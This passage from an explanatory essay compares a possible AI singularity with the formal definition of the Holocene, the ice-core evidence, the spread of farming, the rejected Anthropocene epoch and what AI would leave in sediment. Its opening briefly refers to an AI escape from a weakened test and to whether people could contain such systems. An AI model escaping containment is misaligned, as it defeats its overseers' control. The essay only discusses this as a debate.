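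None of the five definitions includes loss of control, and Good even hoped for an explosion that people could control. Barrat therefore agreed with Altman's sentence for a reason that Altman had not given, and that fits poorly with Altman's belief that the singularity would probably turn out well. One escape from a weakened test cannot settle the factual question between Barrat and Marcus, which is whether people could reliably contain such systems if they tried.

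Even if everybody agreed on terms, a larger factual disagreement would remain about how soon AI systems will be able to carry on AI research without people, and whether progress will then speed itself up. Clark expects all of science to accelerate within a few years. Marcus thinks superintelligence probably will not arrive this decade. Bostrom says AI systems lack continual learning, the ability to build on experience from one job to the next. Without it, he says, using an AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

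One of Anthropic's experiments gives some support to both sides. The company gave its Claude models an open-ended problem in AI safety research and measured how much of the gap between a poor result and the best achievable one they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week, and the AI agents closed 97 per cent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models were still much weaker at deciding which goals to pursue. A system that could also choose its own research problems and learn from the results would settle much of the argument about AI research, but not Clark's larger claim about science, since a clinical trial can take years however quickly a machine designs the drug.

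## How geologists fixed the start of the Holocene

Nobody has the authority to decide which meaning of "singularity" is correct, so the disagreement between Altman and Marcus could continue indefinitely. Geologists have a procedure for deciding when a unit of time began. They choose one level in one deposit, vote on it several times, and treat it as the start of the unit everywhere on Earth. For the Holocene, that level is 1,492.45 metres down a borehole in the Greenland ice sheet.

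### One level in one deposit

Geologists once described each unit of time by the rocks and fossils typical of it. Units described in different places sometimes overlapped or left gaps, so since the 1970s geologists have fixed only the base of each unit, and each unit ends where the next begins. The agreed reference point for a base is called a GSSP (Global Boundary Stratotype Section and Point). It is nicknamed a "golden spike" because geologists have driven metal markers into some of the rock faces.

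The TimeScale Foundation's *GSSP Rules* require proposers to give the exact location and show that the deposit is complete across the boundary, with enough material above and below it. The site must be protected and accessible to other researchers. The proposers also name a primary marker and some secondary ones, which are changes that geologists can recognise in deposits elsewhere, such as the first appearance of a fossil species or a reversal of the Earth's magnetic field. Markers only help geologists find the same moment in other places. The chosen level in the deposit defines the boundary, which would stay where it was even if somebody later found the fossil species a metre further down.

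A working group chooses between the candidate sites and sends its choice to a subcommission, which covers one stretch of geological time. The proposal then goes to the International Commission on Stratigraphy, where it needs 60 per cent of the vote, and finally to the executive committee of the International Union of Geological Sciences.

Geologists can use this procedure only in hindsight, because they need layers above the boundary as well as below it, and they need to have found the marker on several continents.

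### More than a century without a formal start

The French zoologist Paul Gervais introduced the term "Holocene", meaning "entirely recent", in the late 1860s for the warm period since the last ice age. Walker, Johnsen and colleagues (2009), in *Formal definition and dating of the GSSP (Global Stratotype Section and Point)*, write that an international congress adopted the term in 1885, but that there was no agreed reference level for more than a century afterwards. In 1969 a commission chose a round number, 10,000 radiocarbon years before 1950. The choice was unlucky because radiocarbon years differ from calendar years, and samples from a span of about 600 calendar years around that time all give nearly the same radiocarbon age.

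Meanwhile researchers looked for a suitable deposit. They tried a core of old seabed from the botanical garden in Gothenburg, but the boundary in it was unclear. Mud on the deep ocean floor builds up too slowly to show short periods. Shallower deposits have gaps because the sea stood up to 130 metres lower during the ice age and the exposed seabed eroded. Lake mud is more complete, but plants and animals spread at different speeds after a warming, so a boundary based on tree pollen might fall centuries later in one lake than in another.

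Central Greenland's ice is a good record of past climate because snow falls there every year and its chemistry responds to the weather at once. A working group formed in 2004 proposed marking the start of the Holocene in a Greenland ice core called NGRIP2, and the International Union of Geological Sciences ratified the proposal in May 2008. The obvious objections were that the ice sheet might melt, that it has almost no fossils, and that nobody can examine the level on site without drilling a new hole. Walker and colleagues replied that quarrying and erosion threaten rock faces too, that the boundary is based on a change in climate rather than fossils, and that anyone can apply to see the core in Copenhagen.

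### The signals in the ice

The boundary marks the end of the Younger Dryas, a cold phase that lasted from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. Several properties of the ice change at the boundary, and each is evidence about a different part of the climate.

Water contains a little of the heavy isotopes oxygen-18 and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). Heavy water molecules condense more readily than light ones, so air that cools on its way to Greenland loses more of them, and the snow that finally falls has less oxygen-18 when the climate is colder. Scientists express the difference from ordinary seawater in parts per thousand, as δ¹⁸O for oxygen-18 and δD for deuterium. The two normally change together in a ratio of about one to eight. Subtracting the shared part leaves the deuterium excess, d:

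d = δD − 8δ¹⁸O

For example, snow with a δ¹⁸O of −40 and a δD of −310 has an excess of 10. The excess depends mostly on conditions where the water evaporated, especially sea surface temperature. It is therefore evidence about where Greenland's snow came from, while oxygen-18 mainly reflects how cold Greenland was.

Steffensen (2008) and co-authors measured both at a resolution of one to three samples a year, along with dust and the thickness of the annual layers. In *High-Resolution Greenland Ice Core Data Show Abrupt Climate Change Happens in Few Years*, they fitted each signal with a straight ramp from one stable level to another, which gives these dates:

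| Signal | What it reflects | Start of change (years before 2000) | End of change | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | Dryness of Asian deserts | 11,711 | 11,661 | 50 years |
| Oxygen-18 | Air temperature over Greenland | 11,711 | 11,651 | 60 years |
| Deuterium excess | Source of the snow | 11,704 | 11,701 | 3 years |
| Layer thickness | Snowfall | 11,698 | 11,691 | 7 years |

The start and end dates for oxygen-18 are uncertain by about twelve years each, and the others by three years or less. The drop in deuterium excess was by far the sharpest change, so it became the primary marker. It means that the sea surface where Greenland's snow originated was 2 to 4 °C colder than before, even though the climate was warming. Steffensen and his co-authors conclude that as the edge of the cold polar water moved north, moisture from nearby northern seas replaced moisture from the warmer mid-Atlantic.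 They think the winds changed first, because sea ice that reached far to the south could hardly have broken up in three years.

They propose that the change began in the tropics. The tropics and the Southern Hemisphere warmed while the Atlantic currents that carry heat north were weak. The tropical rain belt moved north, the Asian monsoon strengthened, and wetter deserts released less dust. Northern wind patterns then shifted almost from one year to the next, before the sea ice retreated and Greenland warmed. The order of the signals supports this account, although dust levels began to fall only about ten years, give or take five, before the deuterium excess shifted. Climate models of the time could not reproduce changes so large or so fast.

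At the end of the ice age, the winds changed within about three years, but Greenland took about sixty years to warm. The Niels Bohr Institute (2008) therefore overstated the speed of the change when it announced in a press release that "the ice age ended in one year". The only signal that changed within a single year was the deuterium excess at the start of the Younger Dryas, when the climate was turning colder.

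Researchers dated the level by counting annual layers. According to Walker and colleagues, they first counted back to a volcanic layer 8,236 years old in a core from southern Greenland, where heavy snowfall keeps recent years distinct. They then found the same volcanic layer in two cores from further north and continued the count there, reaching 11,703 years before 2000, which they rounded to 11,700. They counted each doubtful layer as half a year, plus or minus half a year, so the total error of 99 years implies about 198 doubtful layers. (The International Commission on Stratigraphy's *GSSP for Holocene Stage* gives the uncertainty as 69 years, but the errors in the two parts of the count, 47 and 52 years, add up to 99.) Most of the 99-year error affects all the signals equally, so their order is much more certain than the date.

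### Finding the level outside Greenland

A boundary found only in Greenland would be of little use elsewhere, so the working group added five supporting sites. The table gives their dates, converted to years before 2000.

| Site | Sign of the boundary | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Two lakes in the Eifel, Germany | Changes in sediment and pollen | 11,640 and 11,650 |
| Splan Pond, eastern Canada | Grey clay gives way to brown organic mud within 5 cm | Between 11,435 and 12,031 |
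| Lake Suigetsu, Japan | Beech pollen falls from over 40 to 20 per cent | 11,602 ± 88 |
| Lake Maratoto, New Zealand | Volcanic ash from about the time the pollen reflects full warmth | 11,770 ± 220 |
| Cariaco Basin, off Venezuela | Colour of the seabed mud changes within about six years | 11,628 ± 32 |

The dates agree with the Greenland count within their margins of error, which is good evidence that the shift in the north was real and widespread. At Splan Pond, midge remains suggest that the temperature rose by about 10 °C.

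The Holocene begins at the same moment everywhere, including places where the climate did not change abruptly. In much of the Southern Hemisphere, warming started before 11,700 years ago and continued gradually, and some places cooled while Greenland warmed. Lake Maratoto in New Zealand has no step in climate that researchers can match with the one in Greenland, so they find the boundary there with the help of a layer of volcanic ash 2 to 3 millimetres thick.

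### Three ages within the epoch

In June 2018 the International Union of Geological Sciences divided the Holocene into three ages. *Formal subdivision of the Holocene Series/Epoch* (Gibbard, 2018) describes the decision as the result of over a decade of work. The first age, the Greenlandian, begins at the same level as the epoch.

Walker, Head and colleagues (2018), in *Formal ratification of the subdivision of the Holocene Series/Epoch (Quaternary System/Period)*, explain the other two subdivisions. The Northgrippian begins 8,236 years before 2000, during a cold spell that came after huge meltwater lakes in North America suddenly drained into the Atlantic. Greenland cooled by about 5 °C. Because the cold spell lasted over a century, the exact boundary is the volcanic layer within it that researchers had already used for the count. The Meghalayan begins 4,250 years before 2000, with a drought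 recorded in a stalagmite from a cave in north-east India. Monsoon rainfall there fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The drought began in two steps about two centuries apart, and the official date is roughly halfway between them.

Geologists already divided the Holocene informally into early, middle and late. Those who formalised the division concede that few long-term trends in the epoch's climate registered worldwide. They therefore marked the boundaries with two short disturbances, though neither compares with the warming that began the epoch.

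### How much changed, and how fast

Greenland warmed by about 10 °C, give or take 4, over about sixty years. Dust in the ice fell to between a fifth and a seventh of its earlier level, and snowfall rose by 40 per cent, according to Steffensen and his co-authors. (The 2009 paper, which Steffensen also co-wrote, gives larger changes, a tenfold drop in dust and a doubling of snowfall.)

Other parts of the climate system changed over thousands of years. Atmospheric carbon dioxide, measured in air bubbles in Antarctic ice, rose from about 190 parts per million at the coldest part of the ice age, some 20,000 years ago, to about 265 soon after the Holocene began. A little over 10 parts per million of that increase came within a century or two of the boundary, but most of it came earlier. Sea level rose by about 130 metres in all. It was still about 60 metres below its present height when the Holocene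 began, and took nearly 5,000 more years to come within a few metres of that height. The last large remnants of the North American ice sheet melted about 7,000 years ago.

So a single date covers different kinds of change. The source of Greenland's snow changed almost instantly. The retreat of the ice was a slow, lasting change, and it was little more than half complete when the epoch officially began.

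An even faster warming had happened 14,700 years ago. Greenland's temperature rose by more than 10 °C, and the main shift in oxygen-18 took three years. Mild conditions lasted for about 1,800 years, until the cold returned in the Younger Dryas. Geologists living 14,000 years ago would have had good reason to think that the ice age was over. The later warming marks the start of an epoch because the warmth lasted, which nobody could have predicted from the speed of the change.

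### One warm interval among many

The Holocene is the latest warm interval of the Quaternary, a period of repeated ice ages that began 2.58 million years ago. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) report that the ice advanced and retreated about every 41,000 years until a million years ago, and about every 96,000 years since. That makes roughly fifty cycles. The previous warm interval, which began about 130,000 years ago, was probably somewhat warmer than the Holocene, and the sea rose several metres above its present level. Greenland also warmed suddenly about 25 times during the last ice age.

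All the other warm intervals since the Quaternary began fall within a single epoch, the Pleistocene, which is about 220 times as long as the Holocene. Lowe, Berkelhammer and colleagues (2019) note that the Holocene is the shortest epoch in the geological time scale. Some geologists have argued that it should not be an epoch. They call the present warm interval the Flandrian and treat it as the latest stage of the Pleistocene. Walker and colleagues kept it as an epoch because geologists everywhere already used that rank, and because the interval has distinctive environments and a "unique anthropological record". The second reason is partly about people, so the Holocene's rank is poor evidence that its climate was exceptional.

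The stability of the Holocene climate is more unusual, at least compared with the ice age before it. Richerson and colleagues cite sediments from off California, where the water temperature fluctuated by about 8 °C over centuries and millennia during the ice age but by only about 2 °C in the Holocene. Sediments from the Arabian Sea and a lake in southern Italy also show strong fluctuations during the ice age, so the instability was not confined to the far north.

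### Where farming began

Archaeologists can follow the change from gathering to farming most closely in the Near East. According to Richerson and colleagues, people there mostly hunted and gathered unspecialised foods before about 15,000 years ago. By 11,000 years ago, they were collecting wild seeds, probably from the ancestors of wheat and barley, and hunting wild sheep and goats. At Jarmo, in what is now Iraq, villagers were growing early domesticated wheat and barley 9,000 years ago, and they processed the grain with much the same tools as earlier gatherers had used.

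Later excavations have dated the earliest Near Eastern farming one or two thousand years earlier and shown that it developed gradually. The ears of wild wheat shatter when ripe and scatter their seeds. Farmers who harvest ears and replant the grain favour plants whose ears stay whole, and in time those plants come to depend on people. In 2006 the archaeobotanists Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox found that this change took more than a thousand years, so people cultivated essentially wild plants for many generations.

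Farming also began independently elsewhere. People in China were growing millet and rice by about 8,000 years ago, and people in Mexico had domesticated maize by about 9,000 years ago. People in New Guinea were cultivating bananas and taro by about 7,000 years ago, and people in eastern North America had domesticated sunflowers and other seed crops by about 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. From the Near East, farming spread across Europe at an average of about a kilometre a year and reached Britain only about 6,000 years ago. Across most of Australia and much of western North America, people still lived by hunting and gathering when Europeans arrived. The change from foraging to farming, which Hanson describes as a sudden change of growth mode, was sudden only on a scale of two million years.

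### Whether the climate made farming possible

Richerson, an ecologist, and the anthropologists Boyd and Bettinger wanted to explain why several unconnected peoples took up farming within a few thousand years, although none had done so in the tens of thousands of years before. Their argument has four steps:

1. During the last ice age, large areas were dry, the air contained little carbon dioxide for plants to grow on, and the climate fluctuated strongly over periods ranging from a decade or less to a thousand years.
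2. People need many generations to develop crops and the skills to live on them, and bad weather can ruin a harvest. Before any group could finish the process, the climate would change again.
3. The Holocene climate was stable enough for the process to continue.
4. Once farming was possible, it was compulsory in the long run. It supports more people on the same land, so farmers outnumbered their neighbours, who had to adopt farming, move or be absorbed.

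A popular alternative explanation for farming is that growing populations ran short of wild food. Richerson and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that populations grow much too fast for this to explain when farming began. A population that grew by 1 per cent a year would increase a thousandfold in about 700 years. Foragers must therefore have reached the limits of their food supply repeatedly during the ice age, and the pace of invention, rather than population growth, must have determined how soon they turned to farming.

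Some finds challenge the claim that farming was impossible during the ice age. In 2015 Ainit Snir and colleagues reported on a 23,000-year-old camp beside the Sea of Galilee, where people had gathered wild wheat and barley and ground the grain. The team also found seeds of weeds that thrive in tilled fields, and suggested that the inhabitants had tried cultivation on a small scale. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, Gordon Hillman and colleagues argued that people began to grow rye during the Younger Dryas because the cold was killing off their wild foods. Other archaeologists doubt this evidence, which consists of only a few grains. Neither case refutes the weaker claim that people could experiment with farming during the ice age but could not come to depend on it.

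The last warm interval is harder to explain, because it lasted more than 10,000 years and modern humans were living in Africa and the Near East at the time, but there is no sign that they farmed. A stable, warm climate was evidently not enough. Defenders of the hypothesis can plausibly reply that these people lacked the tools and shared knowledge of their descendants, but this makes the climate only one of several conditions.

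The claim that farming was compulsory in the long run is hard to test, because supporters can always say that foragers in California or Australia needed more time. Economists have had more success comparing regions. Quamrul Ashraf and Stelios Michalopoulos found in 2015 that farming appeared earliest where the climate varied by a moderate amount. They suggest that a very stable climate gave foragers little reason to experiment, while a very unstable one destroyed what they had learned. This supports the idea that extreme instability prevented farming but counts against the idea that more stability was always better. The test is indirect, because they had to use twentieth-century temperature records in place of prehistoric ones.

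In a 2024 study, Andrea Matranga stresses the seasons instead. Northern summers were hotter and northern winters colder around the start of the Holocene than they are now, because of slow changes in the Earth's orbit. He argues that people settled down to store food for the lean months, and then invented farming. He found that both the invention and the spread of farming were more likely where the seasons differed more. His explanation is compatible with that of Richerson and colleagues, because a climate can have harsh winters and still change little from decade to decade.

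"The start of the Holocene" therefore refers both to a shift in climate and to the arrival of conditions in which farming could last. Geologists can date the climate shift to within a century and find it in the seabed off Venezuela. The arrival of farming conditions has no boundary reference point because people began farming thousands of years apart, and in some places never did.

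## Why geologists refused an Anthropocene epoch

Some geologists thought that human changes to the Earth since about 1950, unlike the spread of farming, were sudden enough for a single layer to mark their start. In 2023 they proposed ending the Holocene in 1952 and using a layer of mud in a Canadian lake to mark the start of a new epoch, the Anthropocene. The subcommission responsible for recent geological time rejected the proposal by 12 votes to 4.

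### From an outburst to a working group

Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, came up with the name "Anthropocene" at a meeting in 2000. According to the Geological Society of London, after listening to repeated accounts of alarming changes in "the Holocene", he burst out, "Stop it! We're no longer in the Holocene", then paused for a word and said "the Anthropocene". He later found that the lake ecologist Eugene Stoermer had already been using the word, and invited him to co-write a proposal.

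In a two-page newsletter article, *The Anthropocene*, Crutzen and Stoermer (2000) listed ways people had come to rival natural forces. Fertiliser factories, for example, fixed more nitrogen than all the natural ecosystems on land, and people had transformed 30 to 50 per cent of the land surface. They suggested that the Anthropocene began in the late eighteenth century, when ice cores show greenhouse gases starting to rise and James Watt improved the steam engine. They admitted that any exact date was "somewhat arbitrary" and that some people might want to include the whole Holocene.

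In 2009 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy set up the Anthropocene Working Group on the initiative of its chair, Philip Gibbard, who later became a leading opponent of an epoch. The group soon preferred a later start than Crutzen and Stoermer had proposed. Researchers had described a steep rise in many social and environmental trends from about 1950, which they called the Great Acceleration, and much of it had left traces in mud, ice and coral (Head, Zalasiewicz and colleagues, 2022, *The Anthropocene is a prospective epoch/series, not a geological event*). In a binding ballot in May 2019, the group voted 29 to 4 for a formal unit starting in the mid-twentieth century (Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, *Working Group on the 'Anthropocene'*).

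### The mud of Crawford Lake

In July 2023, the researchers announced that they had chosen Crawford Lake in Milton, Ontario, from 12 sites they had considered (Science News Explores, *Canada's Crawford Lake seems to mark when the Anthropocene began*). The lake is small and deep, and its bottom water hardly mixes with the water above, so the mud lies undisturbed. Each year leaves a layer of organic matter capped by calcite that forms in summer, so geologists can count the years, as they do in Greenland's ice (McCarthy, Patterson and colleagues, 2023, *The varved succession of Crawford Lake, Milton, Ontario, Canada*). Such deep water usually lacks oxygen, but Patterson, McCarthy and colleagues (2024) report in *The varved sediment succession of Crawford Lake, Ontario, Canada* that Crawford Lake's has some oxygen, which has kept plutonium from moving through the mud.

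Plutonium was the primary marker. It occurs naturally only in minute traces. In November 1952 the United States exploded the first full-scale thermonuclear device, and such tests threw plutonium high into the atmosphere, and it fell worldwide. The working group proposed starting the Anthropocene at the base of the 1952 layer, 17.5 centimetres down one core, where plutonium rises sharply. Other signals change at about the same level, including radiocarbon from the bombs and tiny particles from burning coal and oil. The group also proposed supporting sites in a Japanese bay, a Chinese lake and a Polish peat bog.

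Fallout had very little effect on the climate. It would only have marked the start of the Anthropocene, much as the shift in deuterium excess marks the start of the Holocene. The plutonium-239 in fallout has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so less than a thousandth of it will remain after 250,000 years, and geologists then would have to rely on more durable signals.

The lake also holds evidence of much older human influence. The sediment below the proposed boundary contains pollen from maize that Indigenous villagers grew nearby between about the thirteenth and fifteenth centuries.

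### The vote of March 2024

The working group submitted its proposal in late October 2023. By then Jan Zalasiewicz, who had once led the group, was chair of the subcommission, and Martin Head, another member of the group, was a vice-chair. Because of this possible conflict of interest, they left the running of the ballot to the other vice-chair, Liping Zhou, and the secretary, Adele Bertini. IUGS's *The Anthropocene* (2024), a statement by the International Union of Geological Sciences, says that Zhou and Bertini extended the usual 30 days of discussion to the end of January. Voting closed on 4 March, with this result:

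- 4 members voted for the proposal.
- 12 voted against.
- 3 abstained.
- 3 did not vote, including Zalasiewicz and Head.

The proposal needed 60 per cent and received 25 per cent of the votes cast for or against it. (The Institut Botànic de Barcelona (2024), drawing on early news reports, gives two abstentions.)

Zalasiewicz asked the union to annul the vote. *'Grave violation'* (Angus, 2024), an article on a website that supported the epoch, reprints his report. In it he wrote that he and Head had opposed the ballot as premature. He also wrote that the union's ethics commission had found that the process treated the working group unfairly and had recommended suspending any vote. The commission had not examined whether a vote would be valid, and its report reached him on 5 March, after the result was out.

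His most serious charge was that 11 of the 16 voters had passed their term limit. Under the commission's statutes, he wrote, members lose their vote after 12 consecutive years. His count of 16 apparently left out the abstentions. If he was right, only five votes were valid, too few for a quorum. The published totals do not show how those five members voted, so the valid result could have been anything from 5–0 against to 4–1 in favour.

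IUGS replied that Zhou and Bertini had acted "with complete integrity" and followed the statutes, but its statement did not discuss the term limits. Of the 17 subcommission chairs who vote in the International Commission on Stratigraphy, 15 supported accepting the result, one abstained and one declared a conflict of interest. IUGS approved the rejection on 20 March (IUGS, 2024). In the long version of its statement, *The Anthropocene*, IUGS also accused Zalasiewicz and Head of starting a "campaign" against the vote. A second, undated version omits this accusation.

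Supporters and opponents of the proposal both had official roles in deciding it. Zalasiewicz and Head held office in the subcommission that judged their own group's proposal. Stanley Finney, the union's secretary general, was one of the two officials on whose authority it approved the rejection, and he had co-written papers arguing against an epoch. A subcommission with newer members might have voted differently. Still, the specialists rejected the proposal by three to one, which suggests that procedure was not the only reason it failed.

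### A record shorter than a lifetime

One objection was that the new epoch would have been only 72 years old, whereas the other units of geological time span thousands or millions of years. The objection is weaker if judged by proportion alone. The Holocene is about 160 times as long as the proposed Anthropocene was in 2024, but the Pleistocene was longer than the Holocene by an even larger factor.

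It is harder to show that the change will last. Greenland warmed suddenly 14,700 years ago, but the warming did not last, and geologists do not give it an epoch. In a press statement that Angus reprints, the working group called the current changes "collectively irreversible" and counted more than 100 durable signals of them in sediments. Extinct species will not come back, and species that people have carried to other continents will leave descendants there. Crutzen and Stoermer had already cited a calculation that carbon dioxide emissions could disturb the climate for 50,000 years.

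The size of the change also supports the group's position. Carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 312 parts per million in 1952 to about 425 in 2025. That increase is larger than the rise of about 75 parts per million from the coldest part of the ice age to the early Holocene, which took more than eight thousand years. Geologists have also accepted a smaller change, a drought, as the start of the Meghalayan Age.

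Forecasts based on the chemistry of carbon dioxide are much better evidence of a lasting change than the speed of warming alone, but they are still forecasts. When geologists ratified the start of the Holocene, they had more than 11,000 years of later deposits to confirm that the warmth had lasted.

### Ruddiman's early farmers

Another objection was that people had begun to change the planet long before 1952. The American climate scientist William Ruddiman argued in 2003 that farmers had altered the atmosphere thousands of years before the first factory. Ice cores show that in earlier warm intervals, carbon dioxide and methane mostly peaked early and then declined. In the Holocene, however, carbon dioxide stopped falling about 7,000 to 8,000 years ago and rose by roughly 20 parts per million before industry began. Methane began to rise about 5,000 years ago.

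Ruddiman attributed the carbon dioxide to farmers clearing forests, and the methane largely to flooded rice fields and livestock. He estimated that without farming, carbon dioxide would have been about 40 parts per million lower by the eighteenth century, and ice might already have begun to build up in northern Canada.

Critics doubted that so few people could have had such an effect, and Ruddiman replied that early farmers cleared far more land per person than later ones. Carbon isotopes are a harder problem for him. Plants take up relatively more of the light isotope, so burning forests should have left a clear excess of it in the air. The excess in Antarctic ice is small, which suggests that most of the extra carbon dioxide came from the ocean. Ruddiman's defenders answer that growing peat bogs were absorbing light carbon at the same time. Carbon dioxide also stayed high for a long time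 during a warm interval about 400,000 years ago, when there were no farmers, although researchers disagree about how closely that interval matches the Holocene.

If Ruddiman is right, his hypothesis counts against defining the epoch as the time when people began to influence the climate, but it does not rule out a new epoch starting in 1952. The early farmers he describes kept the climate roughly as it was by cancelling a natural cooling, whereas emissions since 1950 have taken the atmosphere far outside its Holocene range.

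### One date for a change that came at different times

People also changed different places at different times, and researchers have proposed starting dates tens of thousands of years apart. Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin, for instance, suggested 1610 in a 2015 paper.

| Possible start | Change | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| From about 50,000 years ago | Many large animals die out as people spread | The dates differ between continents |
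| About 7,000 years ago | Farmers clear forests and carbon dioxide begins to rise | The rise is slow and its cause is in dispute |
| 1610 | Carbon dioxide dips, perhaps because forests regrew after mass deaths in the Americas | The dip is only several parts per million |
| Late eighteenth century | Industry begins to run on coal and steam | Industry spread gradually from a few countries |
| 1952 | Plutonium from bomb tests falls worldwide | Farming and most of the industrial revolution come earlier |

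*The Anthropocene Is More Than a Time Interval* (Edgeworth, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) compares asking when the Anthropocene started with asking when the English language started. It argues that even the Great Acceleration had no exact beginning. The number of giant dams, one of the trends used to show this acceleration, rose steeply in the twentieth century, but Americans were building the Hoover and Grand Coulee dams in the 1930s, and the world had hundreds of thousands of smaller dams by the early 1900s.

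Head and colleagues reply that every boundary in the time scale cuts through processes already under way. The largest known mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, followed volcanic emissions that lasted many thousands of years and disturbed the climate and oceans for hundreds of thousands. Geologists find the boundary there useful, although no boundary could put all the causes and effects on one side. The start of the Meghalayan Age falls between phases of building on a temple staircase at Tell Mozan in Syria, which has caused archaeologists no difficulty. Historians likewise need terms with a fixed start date, such as "the fifteenth century", as well as terms like "the Renaissance", which reached different cities at different times.

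The Holocene also began unevenly and still has a single starting date, which answers the claim that an uneven change cannot have one. But this doesn't show that geologists need a formal starting date in the 1950s. The Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy says that a new unit should be useful as well as scientifically justified. A geologist who finds the same climate shift in Venezuela and Japan needs a common reference point to relate the two deposits, but for the 1950s geologists can already use calendar dates.

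### An event instead of an epoch

*A practical solution* (Gibbard, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) set out the opponents' alternative, which was to treat the Anthropocene as a geological event. An event in this sense is a transformation rather than a division of time, so it needs no reference deposit, official start or vote, and it can begin at different times in different places. The Great Acceleration would be its most intense phase so far. The proposal divided people who had worked together on the Holocene. Michael Walker, who led the work on the Holocene's formal definition, joined Gibbard, while Head, who had helped Walker divide the Holocene into three ages, defended the Anthropocene epoch.

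Their main comparison is the oxygenation of the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago. Until then the air contained almost no free oxygen. Photosynthetic microbes released it as waste, and eventually enough built up to rust iron on land and change the chemistry of the sea. Although the oxygenation took about 25,000 times as long as the Holocene has lasted, and later animals could not have lived without it, it is not a unit of the geological time scale.

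Head and colleagues object that "event" usually means something much shorter. In the study of recent ice ages, events are nearly simultaneous over wide areas, so geologists can use them to match deposits. Some geologists do not accept the oxygenation as a single event because it lasted so long. Head and colleagues also object that Gibbard's event reaches back at least 50,000 years and has such loose limits that each discipline would draw them differently. Edgeworth and colleagues reply that the event is a transformation rather than a stretch of time, and that asking for its length misses the point. This flexibility makes the idea convenient for historians and archaeologists, but it also makes it hard to say what evidence would show that a change was not part of the event.

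The choice between "event" and "epoch" does not depend on how much people have changed the planet. A geological event can be a far larger change than the one at an epoch boundary, as the oxygenation of the atmosphere was. *The Anthropocene is best understood as an ongoing, intensifying, diachronous event* (Walker, Bauer and colleagues, 2023) describes the human event as comparable in significance with other great transformations. Edgeworth and colleagues say that because the event is still going on, nobody can yet tell whether it will prove to be a change on the scale of an epoch, a longer period or something else.

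The refusal was therefore a decision about a formal epoch, not a finding that human influence is small. Edgeworth and colleagues, who opposed the epoch, accept the evidence of human impact and say that the vote rejected only the proposal for an epoch starting in about 1950. IUGS called the Anthropocene "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system" and expected people to go on using the word informally. Some critics nevertheless took the refusal as a finding that human influence is small. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, a member of the working group, accused the subcommission of "denying the obvious". The University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* expressed concern that leading geological bodies were negating the evidence of human impact.

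The Meghalayan remains the youngest age in the official table of the International Commission on Stratigraphy, and the subcommission now lists the Anthropocene Working Group as a former group. Its members have continued the research. McCarthy, Patterson and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution analysis of the varved succession at Crawford lake*, examined the mud across the proposed boundary in finer detail, and still called the Anthropocene "proposed" in their title. More measurements may define the layer more precisely but are unlikely to settle the dispute, because the subcommission's members already thought the signals in the mud were clear when the working group asked for time to add further results in 2023.

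## Whether a singularity would be comparable to the start of the Holocene

At the start of the Holocene, the snow falling on Greenland changed, while the ice sheets kept retreating and the sea kept rising. Over the next several thousand years, people in many places took up farming. Geologists define the epoch by the change in the snow alone. A singularity might match one of these changes but not the others, so this section compares geological traces, the state of the planet and human life separately.

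### What software would leave in the ground

A program more intelligent than every human being could run for a century without leaving a layer in the sediment. Only the material consequences of a singularity, such as mines, waste, fallout and extinctions, could mark a geological boundary, and geologists could place one only in retrospect.

Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, worked out which consequences would last. Gavin Schmidt is a climate scientist at NASA and Adam Frank is an astrophysicist. They asked whether geologists could detect an industrial civilisation that had existed many millions of years before people, and to answer that they had to estimate what the present one will leave behind. (They took the name from a race of intelligent reptiles in a 1970 *Doctor Who* story, and they strongly doubt that any such civilisation existed.)

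Buildings and machines will leave very little trace. Cities cover less than 1 per cent of the Earth's surface. The oldest large area of land surface still exposed, in the Negev desert, is about 1.8 million years old, and the oldest mud on the ocean floor is about 170 million years old. Collectors have found only a few thousand nearly complete specimens of all the dinosaurs that ever lived, so a species as young as *Homo sapiens* might leave none. Schmidt and Frank conclude that after about four million years there is little chance of finding a civilisation's objects or the fossils of its members. The historian Franz Mauelshagen notes that geologists already find "technofossils", the remains of manufactured things, in the ground beneath cities, but much of that ground will erode away.

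Chemical traces in ocean mud last longer. Deep-sea mud old enough to matter here built up at a few centimetres per thousand years at most. At three centimetres per thousand years, the three centuries since mass production began would leave nine millimetres of mud, the time since the 1952 bomb tests about two millimetres, and a ten-year intelligence explosion 0.3 millimetres. Burrowing animals stir the top few centimetres of the seabed, so they would blur any boundary there. Schmidt and Frank expect a layer a few centimetres thick that seems to appear almost at once. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for other civilisations, puts all the pollution of the period within one centimetre.

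The Holocene layer would not be much thicker, since 11,700 years at the same rate come to about 35 centimetres of sediment. Schmidt and Frank expect that geologists many millions of years from now will associate the loss of large mammals at the end of the last ice age with the same event as factories and plastics. The start of the Holocene, the first farms, the steam engine and any singularity of the 2030s would then belong to a single boundary, and geologists could not tell from the sediment which of them had been the most important change.

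Most of the individual signals would not be unique either. About 56 million years ago, a large amount of carbon entered the air and sea in perhaps less than 5,000 years. Temperatures rose by 5 to 7 °C, and 30 to 50 per cent of one group of seabed organisms died out. Almost every change found in deposits from that time is similar in direction and size to the changes now under way. Present changes look faster, but Schmidt and Frank doubt that anyone could detect an onset of a few centuries or less in deposits that old. The distinctive markers would be plastics, synthetic molecules and, after a nuclear war, two long-lived isotopes, plutonium-244 (half-life 80.8 million years) and curium-247 (15 million years).

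All of these markers could form without AI. An AI boundary would require a marker that industry without AI would not have left, such as evidence of mining on a far larger scale or of the sudden disappearance of people and their cattle. A superintelligence that ran on sunlight and recycled its metals would leave a smaller trace than people do now. Schmidt and Frank describe a similar paradox. The longer a civilisation lasts, the larger its trace should be, but to last it has to become cleaner, which makes its trace smaller.

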